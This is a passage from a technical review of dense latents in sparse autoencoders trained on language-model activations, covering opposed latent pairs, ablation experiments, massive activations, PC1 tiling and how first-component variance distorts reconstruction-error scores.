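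$$a = \text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a)$$

because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying by $v$ gives

$$a v = \text{ReLU}(a)\, v + \text{ReLU}(-a)\,(-v)$$

Both coefficients on the right are now at least zero, so an SAE can reproduce $av$ exactly with one latent along $v$ and another along $-v$. If $a = 3$, the first latent has strength 3 and the second is off. If $a = -2$, the first is off and the second has strength 2. Exactly one latent fires on each token where $a$ isn't zero. If $a$ is positive about as often as it is negative, each latent fires on about half of all tokens.

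One latent could be enough. If $a$ never falls below −5, the SAE could put $-5v$ into its constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ and use a single latent with strength $a + 5$. That latent would be active on nearly every token, even those where $a$ is close to zero. With a pair, the SAE can leave both latents off on those tokens with little loss of accuracy. The strengths are also usually smaller with a pair, which lowers an L1 penalty.

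For a dense subspace with $r$ dimensions, the same step applies to each coordinate:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{r} a_j v_j = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \big[\text{ReLU}(a_j)\, v_j + \text{ReLU}(-a_j)\,(-v_j)\big]$$

This takes $2r$ latents, of which $r$ are active on a typical token. A different choice of directions can reduce the total to $r + 1$, but a typical token still needs $r$ active latents. Any $r - 1$ latents span at most $r - 1$ dimensions, so no finite dictionary can exactly reproduce most points in the subspace with fewer than $r$ active latents.

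An SAE with a larger dictionary can approximate a subspace using fewer active latents. In a plane, for example, 360 latents spaced one degree apart come within half a degree of any vector, so a single active latent leaves an error of less than 1 per cent of the vector's length. But the number of latents needed grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes this infeasible for a 24-dimensional subspace. An SAE with 64 active latents per token would have to use about 24 of them on such a subspace or leave part of it out.

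The pairs come from a design choice, the ban on negative strengths. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each correspond to one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm whose objective rules out negative strengths. Removing that restriction gives AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ strengths that are largest in absolute value. In one of their examples, a single latent has a positive strength on "man" and a negative one on "woman". A signed latent uses one dictionary entry instead of two, but it is active on just as many tokens as the pair it replaces. Allowing negative strengths would therefore remove the pairs without making the component less dense.

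An opposed pair doesn't have to have opposite meanings, either. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate that if a fraction $p$ of features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs $H(1 - p/2)$ latents where an ordinary one needs $H$. On activations from two models, their signed SAEs with 16,384 latents reconstructed about as well as ordinary gated ones with 32,768. But in a blinded audit, the two sides of a latent rarely had recognizably opposite meanings. The gain in accuracy isn't consistent either, since *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that AbsTopK reconstructed the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, worse than TopK did.

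### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues looked for opposed pairs in trained SAEs. For each latent $i$ they computed an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\!\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \cos\!\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ are the latent's encoder and decoder weights. If another latent is nearly opposite in both, the two cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. A near-duplicate would also score close to 1, but they checked for duplicates and found none. Most of the latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

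A related workshop abstract, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, adds that the two latents of a pair never fire on the same token, as the derivation predicts. It also reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different dense latents that span the same subspace. This is expected because the directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ can be rotated within their plane without changing how many latents the SAE needs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reproduces the effect in a synthetic model, where SAEs recover the subspace of a low-rank group of features but not the individual features. The subspace is therefore a better unit of study than the single dense latent.

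The evidence so far fits a signed, low-rank component in the activations equally well whether or not the model uses that component. Any direction that varies a lot on both sides of the mean should produce a pair, even if it carries only noise.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that dense latents come from the model's activations rather than from SAE training alone. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on a billion tokens of text, using activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last of its 26 layers. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from every activation and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and SAEs trained on the remaining activations still learned many dense ones. Longer training didn't eliminate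 dense latents, whose number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence against the idea that training produces dense latents regardless of the data. The usual worry about ablation doesn't apply, because the language model never runs on the altered activations. The result is weaker evidence about what the deleted subspace contained. The control matched the number of latents but not the variance along their directions, and a latent that fires on half of all tokens usually accounts for much more variance than one that fires on a thousandth of them. An SAE learns a dense latent when doing so greatly reduces the error on many tokens, so deleting the directions with the most variance could prevent dense latents whatever those directions represent.

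Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of sparse features. If many sparse features share a small component along $v$, their total along $v$ is nonzero on almost every token, and an SAE might use a dense pair to represent it. Deleting $v$ removes this total just as it would remove a dedicated variable that the model maintains on every token.

The number of dense latents depends partly on how sparse the SAE is. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 SAEs began to learn many dense latents at around 256 active latents per token, and especially at 512. GPT-2's activations have only 768 dimensions, so at that point something close to PCA becomes competitive with a sparse solution. The number is more stable at ordinary sparsity. When Sun and colleagues compared SAEs with different L0 values and dictionary sizes, the latents aligned with PC1 neither disappeared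 nor became much more common.

The last layer is also atypical. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the dense subspaces of every pair of layers. They found one fairly stable subspace in layers 0 to 4, another in layers 10 to 22, and a sharp change in the last few layers, where the number of dense latents also rises. The stability of the middle layers fits the idea that the dense subspace holds information the model carries forward. However, the control, which used 100 random non-dense latents from each layer, is weak. These latents overlapped very little between layers, but with about 16,000 latents per layer, two such samples would mostly contain different features even if every sparse feature persisted from one layer to the next.

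### What the dense latents represent

If the dense subspace is real structure, researchers should be able to say what the model stores there. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes. The type of evidence varies widely between classes, and only two have support from experiments that change a latent's direction and observe the model's output.

The best causal evidence concerns a class of dense latents tied to the model's confidence. The model multiplies its final activation by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to give each token in the vocabulary a score. Directions that correspond to the smallest singular values of $W_U$ barely change these scores. Researchers call these directions the nullspace of $W_U$, although their effect isn't exactly zero. In the SAE at layer 25, only 0.4 per cent of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten directions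 with the smallest singular values. Three quarters of these latents were dense, and those dense ones made up 40 per cent of all the dense latents at that layer.

Large values in the nullspace have little direct effect on the scores, but they can make the model less certain without changing its ranking of the tokens. Just before the unembedding, the model applies RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its overall size, so a larger value in the nullspace shrinks everything else. Suppose the only two plausible next tokens have scores that differ by 2, which gives the likelier one a probability of 88 per cent. If a nullspace component doubles the size of the activation, the difference falls to 1 and the probability to 73 per cent.

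Sun and colleagues tested whether the latents work like this. They set the activation's value along a latent's direction to that of the SAE's constant vector, then measured how much the entropy of the model's predictions changed. Entropy is high when the predicted probabilities are spread over many tokens. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. The activation of one pair tracked the entropy closely, and ablating that pair made the model more confident. When they repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm scale frozen at its original value, most of the effect disappeared, as expected under the proposed mechanism. This is stronger evidence than damage from an ablation alone, because it shows how the direction acts. But other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unclear.

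The other class with causal evidence consists of dense latents in the middle layers that fire on long stretches of text about one topic, but the topic changes from one document to the next. For example, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents and suggest that the direction acts as a kind of register that marks the idea currently active in the text.

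To test this, they gave the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and had it write a continuation. They then removed the pair's subspace, added a vector in one direction or the other at twice the latent's earlier strength in that passage, and had the model write again. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the text that had activated the first latent or to the text that had activated the second. When steering changed the verdict, it would shift in the intended direction about half the time by chance. For the best pairs, it shifted in that direction more than 75 per cent of the time, reaching 81.5 per cent for one pair at layer 13.

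The judge also compared the continuations with examples of the same latents firing in other documents. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, it called between 53 and 80 per cent of the cases unclear, compared with 2 to 5 per cent when the examples came from the same document. So the direction had a specific effect within one text, but no meaning that the judge could recognise across texts. If that holds up, the usual way to interpret a latent, which is to list the passages on which it fires, won't work for these latents. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that the latents represent some abstract property that is hard to put into words. They also added the direction at twice the normal strength, so the experiment shows that it can change what the model writes about, but not that the model normally uses it for that purpose.

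For the alphabet latents, the evidence comes from the weights. At layer 25, 114 latents mainly raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with one particular letter. For the T latent, 99 of the 100 tokens it affected most begin with T. Almost nothing happens between this layer and the scores, so a latent's direction determines most of its effect on them. But only 21 of the 114 are dense, and the examples that Sun and colleagues list are active on 11 to 16 per cent of tokens. Those examples count as dense only because the threshold is 10 per cent, and they look more like common sparse features than like something the model needs on every token.

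The remaining three classes rest on correlations:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. Sun and colleagues counted a latent as one if its rank correlation with such a distance was above 0.4 in absolute value. The latents that track paragraphs didn't react to line breaks inserted artificially, so they seem to follow real paragraphs rather than the formatting.
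- Meaningful-word latents, mostly in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. Given one token of each kind, this grouping tells correctly which is more likely to activate the latent about 80 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues adopted the broad grouping after narrower ones had predicted less well.
- Principal component latents lie along PC1. One pair usually reconstructs most of it, but nobody has found a readable pattern in when these latents fire.

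Position is the most intuitive example of information that a model needs everywhere, but the evidence for it is only correlational, and a direction can correlate with position even if no later layer uses it. Together, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues also point out that a pair may mix several dense variables, since any basis of the subspace reconstructs it equally well. Some of the unexplained latents could therefore be mixtures of variables that would make sense separately.

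### A rank-24 path beside the SAE

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026), make a stronger claim. They propose that activations contain a low-rank dense component that is important to the model's computation and unsuitable for sparse representation, and that it is a major source of dense latents. To test this, they added a small linear path beside the SAE, so that the reconstruction becomes

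$$\hat{x} = U V^\top x + W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $V^\top$ reduces the activation to $r$ numbers, $U$ turns them back into a vector, and $f$ is the list of latent strengths as before. All $r$ numbers can be nonzero on every token without counting towards L0.

They used $r = 24$ at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the dense path covered about 1 per cent of the space. They tried the dense path with BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries of different sizes at once. The number of dense latents fell by up to 84 per cent at the same sparsity, and the remaining latents did better on two tests of how well they capture known concepts.

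This result agrees with the retraining experiment and extends it from the last layer to the middle of the model. In both experiments, most of the dense latents disappear once something else accounts for a small subspace. Together they are good evidence that dense latents reflect a low-rank part of the activations. They don't show that the model stores a separate set of variables there, since a linear path would absorb the sum of many sparse features just as easily.

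Deng and colleagues identify the absorbed component with the top principal components and with outlier dimensions (coordinates with unusually large values). We can infer little about the model from this alone, because principal components minimise squared error, so training pushes the dense path towards them whether or not the model uses them. The identification is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the dense latents of Sun and colleagues, most of which had only a small part of their direction within the top five components. The other 19 directions may account for the difference.

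The evidence about the model comes from ablations. When Deng and colleagues removed the absorbed component from the activations, the model's next-token cross-entropy rose to 7.5 times its normal value. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same subspace, raised it to only 2.8 times, and switching off the 787 SAE latents most closely aligned with the component raised it to 2.9 times. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, removing the component reduced topic classification accuracy from 98.7 per cent to chance, while switching off 2,048 latents aligned with the topics barely changed it. Deng and colleagues conclude that the component is a "computational scaffold" that sparse dictionaries encode redundantly and inefficiently.

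The paper's abstract leaves out several numbers that affect how much these ratios mean: the intact model's cross-entropy, the value that replaced the removed component, the damage from removing 24 other directions with similar variance, and the dense path's effect on reconstruction error.

### How much ablation damage reveals

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component by replacing it with another value and checking whether the model gets worse. The replacement also affects the model, so a drop in performance may not come only from losing the component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing can take a model far from the activations it normally has. Replacing a component with its mean keeps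 the activations closer to normal, but removes only what varies from input to input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least damage. Any constant removes the same information, because a constant doesn't depend on the input. So if zero does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from the effect of an unusual value on the later layers.

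The figure of 7.5 probably includes a lot of this second kind of damage. Delisle and Tan measured a cross-entropy of 3.0 nats for the intact Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text. If the intact model scored about the same in the scaffold experiment, the ablated model scored about 22 nats. Giving equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would score 12.5, and the ablated model would have done worse than that even if the intact one had scored as low as 1.7. To do worse than uniform guessing, a model must confidently predict wrong tokens. Lost information alone wouldn't make it this wrong; that would take a breakdown somewhere in the later layers.

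The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 is also difficult to interpret. If the two subspaces are nearly identical, removing them should have nearly the same effect. They might share 23 directions and differ completely in the last one, which is crucial. Their average squared cosine, a common measure of overlap, would still be 96 per cent. In that case, the crucial direction isn't among the top principal components, and variance is a poor guide to what the scaffold is.

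A second possible explanation is the size of the values. Suppose an activation has a component of 1,000 along some direction, and the removed direction is tilted 3 degrees away from it. The removal leaves about 52 units behind, in a direction where the model's activations may never have had such a value. The largest values in language model activations are extreme enough for small misalignments to matter. A learned path might also subtract slightly more or less than what is there, because nothing forces $UV^\top$ to be an exact projection. Under either explanation, 7.5 doesn't measure how much the model stores in the subspace.

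Delisle and Tan ran a more informative ablation on PC1 alone. They replaced the activation's value along PC1 first with its overall mean, and then with its mean at the same position in the text. The second replacement removes everything that depends on the words but keeps anything that depends only on position.

| Model | Intact | Overall mean | Mean at same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 |
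| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

In Llama, replacing PC1 with its overall mean severely damaged the model's predictions, but replacing it with its mean at each position did no measurable damage. The model therefore depends heavily on this direction having the right value at each position, but gets no measurable benefit from how the value varies between texts. The same is nearly true of Gemma 2 2B. In the Qwen model, using the position mean still left the cross-entropy 1.9 nats too high, so PC1 must also carry information other than position that matters. Both kinds of direction would count as "causally necessary" in a simple ablation test.

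In the scaffold experiment, which also used Gemma 2 2B, removing 24 principal components raised the cross-entropy by 180 per cent. Replacing PC1 alone with its mean, one layer later, raised it by only 6 per cent. The other 23 components may be far more important than the first, or much of the difference may come from what replaced the components in each case.

The topic test has a different problem. A classifier trained on intact activations can fail on altered ones because its inputs have shifted, even if the topic can still be read from them. The remedy is to train a new classifier after the removal. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tried to remove enough directions from small models that a newly trained classifier could no longer read a given property. In layers with 768 dimensions, removing up to 256 directions was enough in only 4 of 16 cases, because the models stored the property so redundantly.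 Delisle and Tan trained new classifiers on Gemma 2 2B activations for four text classification tasks, including news topics and sentiment. Average accuracy was 86.0 per cent both with the full activations and without PC1. This covers only one direction of the 24, but it shows that a direction can dominate the variance and contain almost no information about the topic that isn't available elsewhere. A fall from 98.7 per cent to chance would therefore be much more remarkable in a newly trained classifier than in the original one.

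The usual control for these experiments is to remove random directions, and this control is important in small models. *Refit the Probe* removed 256 random directions from Pythia-160M, a third of the layer, and that alone severely hurt performance on a bracket-matching task. Removing 24 random directions out of 2,304 would probably do almost no damage. It would also be a weak control, because random directions have little variance and removing them barely changes the activations. A fair control would change the activations by the same amount, but along directions that should be unimportant if the hypothesis is right. That is hard to arrange because the dense component, by construction, contains most of the variance.

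Switching off an SAE latent that is partly aligned with a dense direction also removes the part of its contribution that points elsewhere, which other latents may have been cancelling out. In four models, Delisle and Tan took the latents with the largest ablation effects and removed only the part of each one's contribution that lay outside PC1. This caused 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the latents entirely. The damage from switching off 787 aligned latents could likewise come largely from their contributions outside the scaffold, so the figure of 2.9 doesn't reliably measure how much of the scaffold they encode.

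None of this weakens the entropy experiment much. That experiment used the SAE's own constant vector as the replacement value, used a set of other latents as the control, and froze RMSNorm to test a specific mechanism. It is strong evidence that the model uses at least one dense direction. For the scaffold as a whole, the ablations support only the claim that the later layers stop working properly when its values are wrong.

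### Important to the model but not missing from the reconstruction

Even if the strongest reading is correct and the model stores vital information in a dense, low-rank subspace, it doesn't follow that SAEs fail to reconstruct this subspace. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied are part of the reconstruction. Deng and colleagues report redundancy in how latents encode the scaffold, and if hundreds of latents encode it, the SAE is reconstructing it, though inefficiently. If removing the scaffold multiplies the cross-entropy several times over, then replacing the activations with the output of an SAE that failed to reconstruct it would do comparable damage, but good SAEs do far less.

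The dense component could cause reconstruction error without being part of it, because dense latents use up some of the SAE's limited budget of active latents. The SAE at layer 25 has about 105 dense latents, an estimate based on its 21 alphabet latents, which make up a fifth of them. Each dense latent fires on at least 10 per cent of tokens, so on average at least 10 are active per token. If a separate dense path represented the same information, the SAE could use those places for sparse features that it currently leaves out. If so, adding the path should reduce the error outside the dense subspace at the same L0.

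A dense component can end up in the error directly if it varies too little. If the weakest latent that a TopK SAE keeps on a token usually has a strength of 2, the SAE will hardly ever keep a latent for a dense direction whose values stay between −1 and 1. Training then won't preserve such a latent, and the direction stays in the error on every token. The model could still rely on this direction, because a later layer can amplify a small value as easily as a large one. The experiments on dense latents and on the rank-24 path would both miss such a component, because dense latents exist only for directions the SAE has learned to represent, and a path trained to reduce squared error captures the directions with the most variance first.

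## The case that training and measurement create the appearance

An SAE can overlook a direction that varies too little, but sceptics attribute much of the apparent dense structure in SAEs to directions that vary too much. A few extreme values give one direction an enormous variance. That direction takes up latents, the most common sparsity objectives don't determine how the SAE should represent it, and FVU then mostly measures how well the SAE reconstructs it.

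### Massive activations and the first principal component

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a very few values in a model's activations are far larger than the rest, sometimes 100,000 times larger. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on what the text is about.

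These values help the model control attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. A token's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the earlier text is useful. In many models, most of the weight goes to the tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes the effect as an implicit bias, since the sinks pass nearly the same vector to every later token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that massive activations also compress a model's representations into few directions. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the sinks and the compression appeared together once the first token's activation became extremely large.

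A few large values can dominate the variance. Suppose that one token in 100 has the value 3,000 along some direction and all the others have 0. The variance along this direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or about 89,000. If all other directions together have a variance of 3,000, this one accounts for 97 per cent of the total.

Real models give similar results. Delisle and Tan found 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along PC1 at a middle layer in ten models. These were GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen 2.5 7B. The share varies greatly by layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 had 5 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, 93 per cent at layer 3 and 6 per cent after the final normalisation.

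Leaving out the first position of every text and recomputing the components reduced PC1's share from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The dominant direction in these two models is hardly dense, because it is large on only one token per text. But PC1's share stayed at 92 per cent in Pythia 1.4B and 99.7 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, so some later tokens in those models must also have extreme values.

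Outliers can also interfere with SAE training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied "dead" latents, which never fire. If the mean activation is large compared with the variation around it, a latent whose encoder direction points away from the mean starts with a negative input on every token and may never recover. The ratio of the mean's size to that variation predicted how many latents were dead at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.82 or more across 454 combinations of model and layer. Dead latents leave the SAE with fewer latents to reconstruct activations, so outliers in a few coordinates can raise the reconstruction error in all the others. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training, which should remove this cause from their results.

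### One direction, many sets of latents

Delisle and Tan tested whether SAEs trained on the same activations agree on how to represent PC1. For most models they trained five TopK SAEs with different random seeds, each with 64 active latents per token and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation. They used five million tokens of Wikipedia text for training, in passages of at most 128 tokens. They counted a latent as matched if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in another run. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's cross-entropy rose.

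One would expect the most important latents to be the most reproducible, since the data should pin them down best. In the models with a dominant PC1, the opposite happened:

| Model | PC1's share of variance (%) | Top 50 latents matched (%) | All latents matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9 | 6 | 48 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 5.5 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 39.5 | 66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2 | 6 | 63 |
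| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5 | 4 | 62 |
| Pythia 160M | 93.1 | 13 | 49 |
| Pythia 70M | 81.9 | 47.5 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6 | 87 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3 | 92 | 58 |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The gap was smaller in Llama 3.1 70B, where 62 per cent of the top 50 latents had no counterpart, compared with 44 per cent of the whole dictionary, though that model had only two runs.

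Latents partly aligned with PC1 almost never recurred in other runs. Delisle and Tan measured alignment as the squared cosine between each latent's direction and PC1. Only 0 to 2.6 per cent of latents with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.6 were matched, while those below 0.01 recurred at the ordinary rate and the rare latents above 0.6 recurred in every run. They call the middle group tiles, because together these latents cover PC1 and each run covers it with a different set. Every model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of the latents in use, but in the worst case the tiles had 66 times their proportional share of the total importance.

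Tiling can make one direction look like many dense latents. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 106 latents have an alignment of at least 0.01. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 active latents are among these, so they fire on roughly a quarter of all tokens on average, and many must exceed the 10 per cent density threshold. Anyone counting dense latents in this SAE would therefore infer a dense component with dozens of dimensions, although a single direction accounts for most of it. The inflation is much weaker in GPT-2, where PC1-aligned latents fire on about 5 per cent of tokens on average.

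The most important latents in these models are also hard to interpret. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe when a latent fires and another use the description to predict its firing on new text. GPT-2's top 100 latents scored 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, and 100 randomly chosen ones scored 0.75. When the two language models swapped roles, the scores were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.71, so the size of this effect depends heavily on which model writes the descriptions.

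### Why TopK allows tiling and an L1 penalty discourages it

Suppose that the activation is exactly $a v$, where $v$ is the unit vector along PC1 and $a$ is positive. Take any unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, and give the SAE two latents with the directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

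If both latents have the strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their parts along $u$ cancel and their sum is $a v$. Negative values of $a$ need two more latents with the opposite directions. Every choice of $\theta$ and $u$ gives another perfect reconstruction, so there are infinitely many. TopK limits only the number of active latents, and two is far below the limit of 64. The TopK loss is zero for all of these solutions and also for a single latent along $v$, so the random starting point determines which one training finds.

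Let $a = 10$ and $\cos\theta = 0.2$. Each latent has a strength of 25 and contributes 5 along $v$ and 24.5 along $u$, but the $u$ contributions have opposite signs and cancel. A second SAE may use a different vector $u'$, perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. Its directions have a cosine of 0.04 with those of the first SAE, so the two SAEs share no latents by the 0.7 rule, although both reconstruct $v$ perfectly.

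The example also explains the high importance scores. Switching off one of the two latents leaves an error of 5 along $v$ and 24.5 along $u$, with a squared length of 625. Switching off both leaves an error of 10 along $v$, with a squared length of 100. Removing one latent therefore causes about six times the squared error of removing both, because the remaining latent's contribution along $u$ is no longer cancelled. To look for such cancellation in trained SAEs, Delisle and Tan took the latents noticeably aligned with PC1, added up the squared lengths of their separate contributions outside PC1, and divided by the squared length of the combined contribution. The ratio was close to 1 for random sets of latents. For the PC1-aligned latents, it ranged across models from 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B to 457 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

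An L1 penalty breaks the tie. If $e$ is the unit vector along the activation $x$, and unit directions $d_j$ with strengths $z_j \ge 0$ add up to $x$, then

$$\|x\| = \sum_j z_j\,(e \cdot d_j) \le \sum_j z_j$$

The two sides are equal only if every active latent points exactly along $x$. In the example, the pair has a total strength of 50 and the single latent has 10, so a penalty on the sum of strengths favours the single latent.

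Delisle and Tan tested this by adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2. At the highest penalty weight, the share of matched latents in the top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and the FVU outside PC1 only from 0.1394 to 0.1387. The objective therefore strongly affects which latents an SAE learns, even when sparsity and accuracy hardly change.

However, the L1 penalty did not produce the single clean latent described in the proof. The number of partly aligned latents in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73 per cent of the top 50. The penalty did make the representation of PC1 more reproducible, as 72 per cent of these latents now recurred, compared with 3 per cent before. The proof covers only PC1 in isolation, but real activations also contain other features. A latent for another feature can include a little of PC1 without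 increasing the penalty, much as a dictionary can absorb a dense direction by adding it to all its columns.

Comparisons between existing types of SAE also point to the penalty on strengths. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty matched 95 to 100 per cent of the top 50 in all eight models tested. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which control only how many latents fire, did worse on the top 50 than on the whole dictionary wherever PC1 had at least 93 per cent of the variance. The clearest evidence comes from Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and apply their penalty only to whether it fires. In GPT-2 they matched 11 per cent of the top 50, and adding a penalty on the strengths raised this to 98 per cent.

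An SAE can avoid tiling PC1 even without a penalty. When Delisle and Tan started one latent of a GPT-2 SAE along PC1 and trained as usual, the typical number of tiles dropped from 65 to one and the share of matched top latents rose to 68 per cent. But the FVU outside PC1 worsened from 0.149 to 0.165, and about a quarter fewer latents stayed in use.

How bad the top-50 result looks depends partly on how the latents are ranked. Leaving the first position out of the ranking raised the matched share in GPT-2 from 5.5 to 70 per cent with the same SAEs. Replacing each active latent's strength with another of its own active values, instead of zero, also raised the share, to 83 per cent. In Pythia 1.4B, the same replacement raised it only to 27.5 per cent. The tiles are present in either case, but they rank at the top in GPT-2 in large part because zero is an unusual value at an unusual position.

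### Dense solutions when many latents are active

Training can also produce dense latents by routes other than PC1. GPT-2 SAEs drift towards a PCA-like solution when the number of active latents per token, $k$, reaches about 256, and especially at 512. Gao and colleagues detected this by averaging the firing rates of the 768 densest latents, a number chosen to match the dimension of the activation. At $k = 512$, the reconstruction error depended much less on the size of the dictionary, and the latents became worse at capturing known concepts.

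Here the choice of $k$ causes the density, since the SAE represented the same activations sparsely at $k = 32$. But the effect begins when $k$ is about a third of the activation's dimension. For Gemma 2 2B, that would mean more than 700 active latents per token, so the effect is unlikely to explain dense latents in SAEs that use about 64.

The densest latents that kept recurring in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs also give some support to both sides. The densest, active on about 40 per cent of tokens, was stronger later in the text, and the second, active on about 35 per cent, was stronger earlier. This fits the idea that the model tracks position at every token. The third fired on about 30 per cent of tokens, but its large value, nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8, occurred only at the first token. Its smaller values elsewhere had no readable pattern, and Gao and colleagues suspected interference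 from other directions. If they are right, this latent represents something true of only one token in each 64-token text, and counts as dense only because of noise.

They were also sceptical of opposed pairs. The less dense latent of a pair always seemed uninterpretable, so they guessed that it exists to cancel spurious firing by the other. The pairs would then be a training failure rather than the natural encoding of a signed quantity. But cancellation requires both latents to fire on the same token, and the later workshop abstract on high-frequency latents reports that they never do. A signed direction therefore better explains the pairs in that study.

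### How PC1 dominates the error score

Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of the total squared error that lies along PC1. The rest of the error, $(1-\epsilon)$ of it, lies in the other directions, which have a share $1 - w_1$ of the variance. Hence

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}} = \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-w_1} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan call $1/(1-w_1)$ the dominance factor. The approximation is good because $\epsilon$ was below 0.003 in their SAEs.

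In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.9685, so the factor is 1/0.0315, or about 32. Multiplying the SAEs' total FVU of 0.0044 by 32 gives an FVU of 0.14 outside PC1, although the total looks nearly perfect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. One SAE for this model explains 99.96 per cent of the total variance but leaves 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

| Model | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
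|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

By total FVU, the Qwen SAEs are more than 100 times as accurate as those for Gemma 2 2B, but outside PC1 they are the least accurate in the table. Someone who uses total FVU to choose between SAEs for the same model can also reject the one with less error outside PC1. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen activations after whitening them, which rescales the directions so that their variances are more nearly equal. Error outside PC1 fell by 39 per cent, but total error rose by a factor of 2.4.

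Because $\epsilon$ is small, **the reconstruction error also contains almost nothing along PC1, the direction that dominates the activations**. In GPT-2, the SAE reconstructs more than 99.99 per cent of the variance along PC1. PC1 therefore doesn't account for the 14 to 33 per cent that these SAEs miss elsewhere.

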